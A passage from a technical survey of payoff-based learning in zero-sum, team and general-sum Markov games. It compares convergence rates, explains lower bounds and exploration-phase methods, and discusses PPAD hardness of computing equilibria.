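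In the corridor with random moves, where $L=8{,}420$, the formula gives about $2\times10^{19}$ steps for a gap of 0.1 with $\gamma=0.9$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The same kind of calculation gave $10^{69}$ steps for Wei and colleagues and $10^{150}$ for Cai and colleagues.

The constants matter, however, because the number of covers grows like $c^{-3}$ and Zhang does not say how small $c$ has to be. With $\gamma=0.9$, the temperature starts at 51.2, while the payoffs in a local game initially differ by at most 0.1. Even if $c=0.1$ were small enough, it would take at least 150,000 covers for the temperature to fall to 0.1, and until then the players would choose almost uniformly.

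To set the step sizes, each player also has to know the full set of states and the opponent's number of actions. This rules out the minimal-information setting of Ozdaglar and colleagues, where a player may not even know that there is an opponent.

### Where the hitting time enters

The hitting time mainly determines the length of a cover, which is at most of order $L+1$ steps up to logarithms. After $t$ steps the players have completed at least about $t/(L+1)$ covers, which gives the factor $(L+1)^{1/4}$. The number of states $S$ appears explicitly only in logarithms, but it also affects the rate through $L$, which is at least $S-1$. This is because the rarest state takes up at most $1/S$ of the time, so its visits are at least $S$ steps apart on average.

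The hitting time also limits how much the equilibrium values can differ. Play gets from the best state to the worst in $L$ steps on average and earns at most $1-\gamma$ per step on the way, in the units of $w$, so the values differ by at most $L(1-\gamma)$. This makes $q$ smaller and the learning steps larger. If $\rho=(L+1)(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, a sharper form of the theorem multiplies the number of steps by $\rho^4\log(e/\rho)$. In the coin game with $\gamma=0.9$, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 240.

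Zhang does not consider games without a finite $L$. But the proof uses the hitting time only in these two places, and the floor $h$ still limits the length of a cover if some policies can reach every state. In the original four-state corridor, a cover takes at most on the order of $h^{-6}$ steps, since both players have to choose "go" three times in a row. With $\tau^{-4}$ covers and $h$ of order $\tau$, the total is $\tau^{-10}$. The argument suggests a bound of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ for the corridor and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for the two-state game that changes by agreement. The earlier calculation for uniform exploration gave $\varepsilon^{-22}$ and $\varepsilon^{-16}$ for these games.

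Zhang also proves that ARTD is rational against any opponent whose policy converges, but the result comes without a rate.

### Four rates that measure different things

Zhang compares ARTD with three earlier payoff-based methods. The table leaves out logarithms and everything that depends only on the game.

| Method | Policies that the bound covers | Sense | Nash gap after $t$ steps | Fixed in advance |
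|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | Final outer round | High probability | $t^{-1/8}$ | Length of the run, bound on $L$ |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Final outer round | In expectation | $t^{-1/8}$ | Length of the run |
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | All steps | High probability | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | The number $\nu$ |
| Zhang | All steps | High probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | The constant $c$ |

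The first rate comes from the last-iterate bound of Wei and colleagues, so it omits their game-dependent constant $C$. The second rate is the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ result for uniform exploration. It applies to the gap averaged over starting states, while the other three apply to the gap at the worst starting state.

The $t^{-1/8}$ rate looks better than that of Cai and colleagues, but the methods that achieve it have no guarantees for the policies the players use during learning.

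### Why payoff-based learners are slow

*The Harder Path* contains the lower bound. Its proof uses a family of matrix games in which the row player wants a small loss and the column player a large one. Every loss is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is

$$M_u=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-u&\tfrac13+u\\[2pt]\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix},$$

where the players do not know the small number $u$. The column player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each column half the time, whatever $u$ is. The row player's equilibrium probability for the first row is $1/(2-6u)$, which is 0.515 for $u=0.01$ and 0.485 for $u=-0.01$. Only the row player has something to learn.

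Suppose the column player chooses the first column with probability $\tfrac12+d$. The expected losses of the two rows are

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac d3-2du\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12-\tfrac d3 .$$

The unknown $u$ appears only in the product $du$. If the column player is exactly at equilibrium, both rows lose half the time and the row player learns nothing about $u$. The row player therefore gets less and less information about $u$ as the column player approaches equilibrium.

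Each round supplies evidence in proportion to $(d_tu)^2$, so after $T$ rounds the row player can detect $u$ only if $u^2\sum_t d_t^2$ is at least of order 1. The Nash gap is at least $|d_t|/3$, so if the gap falls like $t^{-r}$, the sum of the $d_t^2$ is at most of order $T^{1-2r}$. The row player then cannot detect a $u$ smaller than about $T^{-(1/2-r)}$, whereas it could detect one of order $T^{-1/2}$ if the column player stayed far from equilibrium. If the row player chooses the wrong side, it loses at least $|u|/2$. The gap at round $T$ can therefore be of order $T^{-r}$ only if $r\le\tfrac12-r$, so $r$ is at most 1/4.

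### What the lower bound covers

The theorem shows that for $p$ up to 2, $\big(\mathbb E[\mathrm{gap}^p]\big)^{1/p}$ cannot converge at a rate better than $t^{-1/(2+p)}$. This limit is $t^{-1/4}$ for the root-mean-square gap ($p=2$) and $t^{-1/3}$ for the expected gap ($p=1$).

The expected gap can fall faster because rare deviations add little to it, even when they are large. Two players could explore together in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and otherwise play their best current estimate. Exploration then adds about $t^{-1/3}$ to the expected gap and yields about $T^{2/3}$ informative rounds in $T$ rounds, enough for an accuracy of $T^{-1/3}$. *The Harder Path* gives an algorithm of this kind that matches the bound, but the players must share a random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds.

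Zhang's guarantee holds for every $\delta$ with the same algorithm, and the bound grows only as a power of $\log(1/\delta)$. It therefore implies a root-mean-square bound of the same order, so ARTD matches the $t^{-1/4}$ lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The hardest $u$ shrinks as $T$ grows, so the lower bound concerns guarantees that hold for all games with the same constants. Learning can be faster in a particular game. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a $t^{-1/2}$ rate for games whose only equilibrium has no randomisation, with constants that can be arbitrarily large.

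The other qualification is that the theorem assumes neither player uses the column player's sampled actions, whereas ARTD players do use their own. *The Harder Path* defends this assumption on the ground that the column player already knows its equilibrium strategy. But a column player that sees its own actions can learn $u$, because the first column produces a loss with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac u2$ when the row player chooses each row half the time. The column player could then signal $u$ to the row player by changing its policy according to a code agreed beforehand, and they might beat the bound. The paper concedes that such signalling is hard to rule out mathematically, though no ordinary learning rule would do it.

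### From matrix games to Markov games

A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so under the same assumption about the players' information, no method can guarantee a better rate than $t^{-1/4}$ for all Markov games with finite $L$. The dependence on $L$ in Zhang's theorem is also the best possible. Suppose play cycles through $L+1$ states whatever the players do, and only one state has payoffs, given by $M_u$. After $t$ steps the players have visited that state about $t/(L+1)$ times, so the lower bound becomes $\big((L+1)/t\big)^{1/4}$ up to a constant.

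The dependence on the discount factor is less clear. With one state, the Nash gap is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the matrix game, so the lower bound includes that factor. The sharper form of Zhang's theorem gives $(1-\gamma)^{-5/4}$ for one state when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but the general bound has $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$.

The lower bound may not apply to every Markov game. If the next state depends on both players' actions, it can reveal what the opponent did. In games where it always does, the players have the information that the proof assumes they lack, although ARTD would not use it.

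### Reaching the limit in matrix games

Before 2026, no method without shared randomness reached $t^{-1/4}$ at all rounds. *The Harder Path* includes an algorithm with an entropy bonus, but its players must choose the temperature for a fixed horizon $T$, and the rate holds only near the end of the run. An attempt to prove convergence with a falling temperature failed because the regularised equilibrium can approach the true one too slowly when an equilibrium strategy assigns zero probability to some action.

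Fiegel and colleagues solve this by using the log-barrier and measuring how far the current policies are from satisfying the equilibrium conditions of the regularised game, instead of their distance from its equilibrium. With a temperature of order $t^{-1/4}$ and steps of order $t^{-3/4}$, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ at all rounds with high probability. Zhang uses the same measure for the imaginary policy pair in the ARTD proof.

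*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ when the players choose from general convex sets. But its players observe the exact payoff of their mixed strategies, rather than the payoff of one sampled pair of actions. A player can learn what a strategy would earn by moving a tiny fraction of the way towards it and dividing the change in payoff by that fraction. With sampled actions, noise would hide such a small change.

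They build on a 2025 method by Cai and colleagues, in which the players stay close to the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning method proposes. For matrix games with sampled actions, that method converges at a rate of $t^{-1/5}$.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

If the row player in the game $M_u$ sees which column its opponent chose, it can estimate the four entries separately. Then it learns $u$ even when the column player is exactly at equilibrium, and the $t^{-1/4}$ lower bound no longer applies.

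Reaching $t^{-1/2}$ is still difficult, because players have to test bad actions without playing them often. If each player explores uniformly with probability $m$, the loss is about $m$ per round, but some pairs of actions come up only when both explore, in a fraction $m^2$ of rounds. Players can then estimate the payoffs of those pairs only to within about $1/(m\sqrt t)$. Balancing the two errors gives $m=t^{-1/4}$, so the total error is also about $t^{-1/4}$, no better than before. Hait and colleagues prove the same rate for this simple strategy.

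Methods for a single player can drop an action once it looks bad. Hait and colleagues show why this fails in a game, using the loss matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&-u\\0&u&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair of third actions has a Nash gap of $2u$. To learn this, the players must try the second row against the third column or the third row against the second column, and both of those pairs have a gap of $1+u$. Players who had eliminated both pairs could never learn $u$.

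Their own algorithm works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, the players estimate the payoff matrix from the previous epoch's data, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier added for each player, and keep the resulting strategies until the epoch ends. In the regularised solution, the less often a player chooses an action, the smaller the estimated gain from switching to it, which compensates for the noisier estimate of its payoff. With $d$ actions per player, the gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$ at all rounds with high probability. In simulations of two security games over ten million rounds, the algorithm beat five others, including those of Cai and colleagues and Fiegel and colleagues.

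*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the bound to $\sqrt{d/t}$ up to logarithmic factors. This rate is optimal up to those factors, because a game whose columns are all identical is a bandit problem with $d$ arms. The players run auxiliary learners but play a weighted average of the auxiliary strategies and an earlier pair that is already accurate. The auxiliary learners need payoffs against each other, but the observed payoffs come from the strategies actually played. A player who sees the opponent's action can correct for this by weighting each observation by the probability of that action under the opponent's auxiliary strategy, divided by its probability under the strategy the opponent played.

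The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column applies each formula to $d=10$ and a target gap of 0.01.

| Method | Opponent's action | Nash gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for $d=10$, gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Hidden | $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/8}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Cai and colleagues (2025) | Hidden | $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| Fiegel and colleagues | Hidden | $d^2t^{-1/4}$ | $10^{16}$ |
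| Zhang, ARTD with one state and $\gamma=0$ | Hidden | $d^{7/8}t^{-1/4}$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |
| Hait and colleagues | Seen | $d^2t^{-1/2}$ | $10^8$ |
| Zhang, observed actions | Seen | $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/2}$ | $10^5$ |

A better exponent of $t$ does not always mean fewer rounds. With ten actions, the bound of Fiegel and colleagues beats the 2025 bound of Cai and colleagues only for gaps below $10^{-7}$, although the factor $d^2$ is Zhang's reading of their proof and may be loose. The omitted constants are also large. With two actions per player and 99% confidence, the first phase of Zhang's method for observed actions takes at least 7 million rounds and guarantees only that the gap is at most about 0.6.

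Both results for observed actions are for matrix games. Neither paper covers Markov games, where the players would also have to estimate the values of later states from a single trajectory.

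## Exploration phases and hardness in games that are not zero-sum

The convergence proofs for zero-sum games rely on each local game having a single value. When the players' payoffs do not cancel, a game can have several equilibria with different values, so their value estimates have no common target. Independent learners can still reach an equilibrium if their interests largely agree, and the exploration margin then limits them in much the same way as in zero-sum games. For arbitrary payoffs, finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even when the whole game is known, so better exploration cannot solve the problem.

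### Holding a policy fixed for a phase

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) address the changing environment by keeping it stationary for a while. Each player has a deterministic baseline policy, and all players keep theirs fixed for an exploration phase of many steps.

1. In every state it takes its baseline action with probability $1-\rho$ and a uniformly random action with probability $\rho$.
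2. After each step it updates its estimate by ordinary Q-learning, $q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\alpha\,(r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a))$, with a step size that shrinks as the pair $(s,a)$ recurs within the phase.
3. When the phase ends, it lists the deterministic policies whose action in every state has an estimate within a tolerance $d$ of the best. If its baseline is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability $\lambda$, the inertia, and otherwise moves to a random policy on the list.

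With $A$ actions, the margin is $\rho/A$. Each player faces a fixed Markov decision process within a phase, so its estimates approach the correct values if the phase is long enough and every state-action pair keeps recurring. Arslan and Yüksel assume only that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of joint actions, because random experiments will eventually produce that sequence.

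Here the baseline is deterministic, so every other action has a probability of exactly $\rho/A$, whereas a softmax learner might never come near its worst-case margin. In the game with two states that change by agreement, with $\rho=0.05$ and both baselines choosing "stay", the state changes once in 1,600 steps on average. A phase of 1,000 steps therefore has more than an even chance of never leaving the first state. In the four-state corridor, players whose baselines choose "stop" need about 4 billion steps to reach the last state.

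A larger $\rho$ shortens this wait but distorts what the players learn, because each player measures payoffs against opponents who are also experimenting. Let $g$ be the smallest nonzero difference between the long-run payoffs of two actions in the same state, against any baselines of the other players. The tolerance $d$ must lie between 0 and $g$, and the total error in each estimate must stay below $\tfrac12\min\{d,\,g-d\}$. Then the estimate for every best action is at most $d$ below the highest estimate, and the estimate for every other action is more than $d$ below it.

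Suppose two players each earn 1 per step if they show the same side of a coin and 0 if they don't, with $\gamma=0.9$. Then $g=1$, and with $d=0.5$ the error must stay below 0.25. The opponent's experiments lower the payoff from matching by $5\rho$, so the condition requires $\rho<0.05$. This is stricter than necessary, because the experiments also lower the payoff of the other action by $4\rho$. Players with accurate estimates would still choose correctly at $\rho=0.4$.

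### Weakly acyclic games

The method works in weakly acyclic games, where players who improve one at a time can always reach an equilibrium. A strict best-reply path is a sequence of deterministic joint policies in which, at each step, one player switches to a best response that improves its payoff. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, at least one such path leads to a deterministic equilibrium, even if other paths cycle.

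Identical-interest games, also known as teams, are always weakly acyclic. Each strict best reply raises the common payoff from at least one starting state and lowers it from none, so no joint policy can recur along a path of strict best replies. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the path must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium. Markov potential games are weakly acyclic for a similar reason.

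The coin game is not weakly acyclic, because it has no deterministic equilibrium. Players who used exploration phases in this game would keep switching indefinitely, because one of them could always gain by doing so. Some zero-sum games are weakly acyclic, such as those in which each player has one action that is always best.

Inertia matters because the players switch simultaneously. If the two players in the matching team start with heads and tails, each learns that it should switch. Without inertia, both switch every time and never match. With $\lambda=0.5$, exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2 each time, after which they match and stop switching.

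### What the phases guarantee

Arslan and Yüksel prove three versions of convergence for weakly acyclic games, all with a small enough $\rho$ and a suitable tolerance:

- For any $\varepsilon>0$, if all phases exceed some length, the baselines form an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every phase from some point on.
- If the phase lengths grow to infinity, this probability tends to 1.
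- If they grow fast enough, the baselines settle on one equilibrium with probability one.

These statements concern the baselines. The policies in play also include the experiments, so their Nash gap need not vanish.

The proof compares the probability that play enters an equilibrium with the probability that it leaves. Let $\ell$ be the number of improving steps that the players may need to reach an equilibrium. If all estimates are accurate for $\ell$ phases, the players reach an equilibrium through inertia and chance with probability at least some $p>0$. They then leave it only after a learning error. With $p=0.01$, guaranteeing a 95% probability of being at an equilibrium requires that learning errors occur in no more than about one in 2,000 blocks of $\ell$ phases. The theorem gives no formula for the phase length, and Arslan and Yüksel refer readers to known rates for single-agent Q-learning.

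One experiment tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state records, with probability 0.7, whether both players cooperated in the previous step. The game has two deterministic equilibria. In one, both players always defect, and in the other they cooperate only when the state indicates past cooperation. With $\rho=0.1$, the players updated their policies 1,000 times from each of 16 starting pairs of policies.

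| Steps per phase | Share of time at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

Short phases are enough here because every step leads to each state with probability at least 0.3. Even the rarest state-action pair occurs about once in 67 steps, so the experiment does not test what happens when some states are hard to reach.

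A team may reach an equilibrium that is not its best one. Suppose matching on heads pays 1 and matching on tails pays 0.1. Two players who both show tails are at an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) notes that such equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In its modified method, each player uses its remembered results from recent phases to estimate the best result it could get, and the players then reach a team-optimal policy with high probability.

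### Phases that do not line up

In the 2015 method, as in that of Wei and colleagues, all players' phases must start and end together so that no player's estimates mix data from before and after an opponent's change of policy. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each player choose its own phase lengths, provided they all lie between $T$ and $RT$ for some common $T$ and $R$.

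Their main change is to keep the step size constant, so that old data lose weight quickly. Suppose an estimate has received 1,000 updates against the old opponent and then 100 against the new one. With step sizes of $1/n$, the old data still carry 91% of the weight, compared with about 0.02% under a constant step size of 0.08. Constant steps leave some noise in the estimates, so the step size must be small and the phases correspondingly long.

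Inertia limits the disruption from the other players. The proof divides time into active periods, in which players may change policies, separated by quiet stretches of at least $T/N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of players. Each player has at most $R+1$ chances to switch in an active period, so with positive probability one chosen player makes the right switch while the others keep their policies. All players then have time to relearn during the quiet stretch.

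The theorem guarantees that for any $\varepsilon>0$, small enough step sizes and long enough phases keep the baselines at an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every sufficiently late step. It is the counterpart of the 2015 result for phases of bounded length, and it does not guarantee convergence to a single equilibrium. The players no longer need a common schedule, but their settings must still be compatible, because the required $T$ depends on everyone's step sizes and on $R$. The limits on $\rho$ and $d$ depend on payoff differences that a payoff-based learner does not know in advance.

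In simulations of a game with two players and two states, the phase lengths were random numbers between 5,000 and 15,000. The baselines formed an equilibrium in 26% of 500 runs at the start, in 62% after 10,000 steps and in 98% after 40,000. With the same settings, the proof gives a much weaker guarantee. Its lower bound on the probability of reaching an equilibrium within two active periods is about $7\times10^{-12}$, before a small correction for learning errors.

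### One rule for zero-sum and identical-interest games

Exploration phases fail in the coin game, and the proofs for zero-sum games do not carry over to team games. The actor-dual-critic rule of Donmez and colleagues converges in both zero-sum and team games. Each policy moves gradually towards the action that looks best, mixed with uniform play at rate $\epsilon$, so every action keeps a probability of at least $\epsilon/A$. The payoff estimates change faster than the policies, and the state values change more slowly than the policies.

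The result for teams covers any number of players. As in the zero-sum case, no player can gain more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating when payoffs are between −1 and 1, and the result relies on the strong assumption that every joint action can lead to every state in one step. Donmez and colleagues say that weaker conditions would be enough for zero-sum games but would complicate the proof for teams.

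That proof cannot rely on Shapley's contraction, so it shows instead that the value estimates hardly ever fall. When one player moves towards a better action, everyone's payoff rises, apart from small errors because the players move at the same time and estimate imperfectly. If the sum of these errors vanishes in the long run, the value estimates can only drift upwards, and since they are bounded, they converge.

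This argument depends on the choice of response. Among all policies that give every action probability at least $\epsilon/A$, the mixed response has the highest expected estimate, so a step towards it never lowers the player's expected estimate. A step towards softmax can lower it. For example, if two actions have estimates 1 and 0, and a player currently chooses the better one 99% of the time, softmax at $\tau=0.5$ would pull that share down towards 88%.

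As with the 2015 method, the equilibrium need not be the best one for the team. Donmez and colleagues also build exploration into the game by treating the random actions as noise in the payoffs and transitions, so that a mixed response in the original game becomes a plain best response in the altered one.

### Why exploration is not enough in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs can have any relation to each other. Finding a Nash equilibrium is then hard even in a two-player matrix game with known payoffs, where it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. A typical PPAD problem is EndOfALine, which uses two small circuits to describe a huge graph. One circuit computes the node after a given node and the other computes the node before it, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another end of a line.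 One must exist, but with $m$-bit node labels, following the line to its end can take about $2^m$ steps.

*Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

Independent learners in a matrix game can aim for a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over all players' actions in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. The best-response cycle in the coin-matching game is an example, since it visits all four pairs of sides equally often and any fixed side would earn 0.5, the same as the cycle's average payoff. If all players use no-regret methods, their average play approaches such an equilibrium in every matrix game.

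This shortcut fails in Markov games. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a discounted general-sum game is PPAD-hard. Someone who knows a game with a last step can solve that step and work backwards. A discounted game has no last step, and a stationary rule must use the same distribution every time play returns to a state. The choice of equilibrium in one state therefore affects the local games in other states, which in turn affect the first state.

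A 2023 result by Foster, Golowich and Kakade also limits approaches that give up stationarity and let the players average over a list of policies from their learning history. Suppose each episode repeats one matrix game $H$ times, and the players' history consists of $T$ pairs of independent policies. A player who deviates can watch the opponent's moves, work out which entry of the list is in use in a number of steps proportional to $\log T$, and then exploit the opponent. If $T$ is much smaller than exponential in $H$, the list can therefore be an equilibrium only if it contains strategies close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Finding such a short list is as hard as finding that Nash equilibrium.

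Yorulmaz and colleagues extend this argument to discounted games by making play after step $H$ irrelevant to payoffs. They choose $H$ proportional to the logarithm of the matrix size, so discounting shrinks the payoffs by only a polynomial factor. For any fixed rational discount factor and any exponent $C$, they obtain an exponent $K$ such that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a list of at most $N^C$ policy pairs with error at most $N^{-K}$, where $N$ is the size of the game's description. The result is conditional on an assumption about PPAD, but it applies even to algorithms that read the whole description and control both players. Because the obstacle is computational, a larger exploration margin would not remove it.

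### The assumption behind the lower bound

The assumption, "ETH for PPAD", is that solving EndOfALine on instances of size $n$ takes exponential time, $2^{\Omega(n)}$, in the form that Yorulmaz and colleagues state. It is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a similar claim about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. In October 2026, a month after their paper, OpenAI's AI refuted ETH with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a running time subexponential in the number of variables $n$.

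The PPAD version, as stated, also fails. The condition that a node is an end of a line can be written as a 3-SAT formula with a few variables per circuit gate, and any satisfying assignment encodes such a node. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT therefore also solves EndOfALine in subexponential time. The proof of the lower bound can no longer rely on its stated assumption.

The conclusion also holds under a weaker assumption. The proof relies on a 2016 reduction by Rubinstein, which turns an EndOfALine instance of size $n$ into a matrix game with roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions. A polynomial-time algorithm for the games would therefore solve EndOfALine in time of about $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$. Assuming that EndOfALine takes time $2^{n^a}$ for some $a>1/2$ is enough to rule this out. Whether this assumption is plausible depends on how fast 3-SAT can be solved. A 3-SAT algorithm with running time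 $2^{\sqrt n}$ would refute it, but one with running time $2^{n/\log n}$ would not. Nobody has proved the assumption, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP.

Computing stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. This result holds whether or not ETH is true.

### A quasi-polynomial algorithm

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give a learning method for general-sum games, with a guarantee that needs no hardness assumption. The method cuts the discounted game off after $L$ steps, where $L$ is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a fixed discount factor, and repeats the shortened game from the same starting state. Each player runs a separate copy of optimistic mirror descent for each state and step.

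The step sizes are larger for decisions later in the episode. Changing a policy early in the episode alters which states the players see later, and so changes the weight of each later decision in a player's regret. Small step sizes early in the episode keep these weights nearly constant, while larger ones later let the policies there adapt faster. After $T$ episodes with exact feedback on every action's value, the average of the players' policies is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of order $T^{-3/(3L+1)}$.

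Halving this error multiplies the number of episodes by $2^{L+1/3}$, and each extra step in the episode doubles this factor. With a fixed discount factor, the total number of episodes is quasi-polynomial, of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ up to logarithms. With $\gamma=0.9$, two players, two actions each and a target of 0.1, the episode has 51 steps and the formula gives more than $10^{400}$ episodes. In the zero-sum case, by contrast, the exponent in Zhang's rate of $t^{-1/4}$ does not depend on the discount factor.

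With payoff-based feedback, the players hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes, which they must all begin and end together. They also keep every action's probability above a floor. The number of samples needed depends on $\kappa$, the smallest probability of visiting a state at a given step under any policies that respect the floor. Yorulmaz and colleagues tested the method on four small games where $\kappa$ is at least 0.05 whatever the players do, and the error fell in all of them.

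In other games, $\kappa$ shrinks with the floor. For the target above, the floor is about $1.2\times10^{-6}$ per action. In the corridor, where both players have to choose "go" three times in a row, $\kappa$ is then at most $3\times10^{-36}$. The length of each block grows in proportion to $1/\kappa$.
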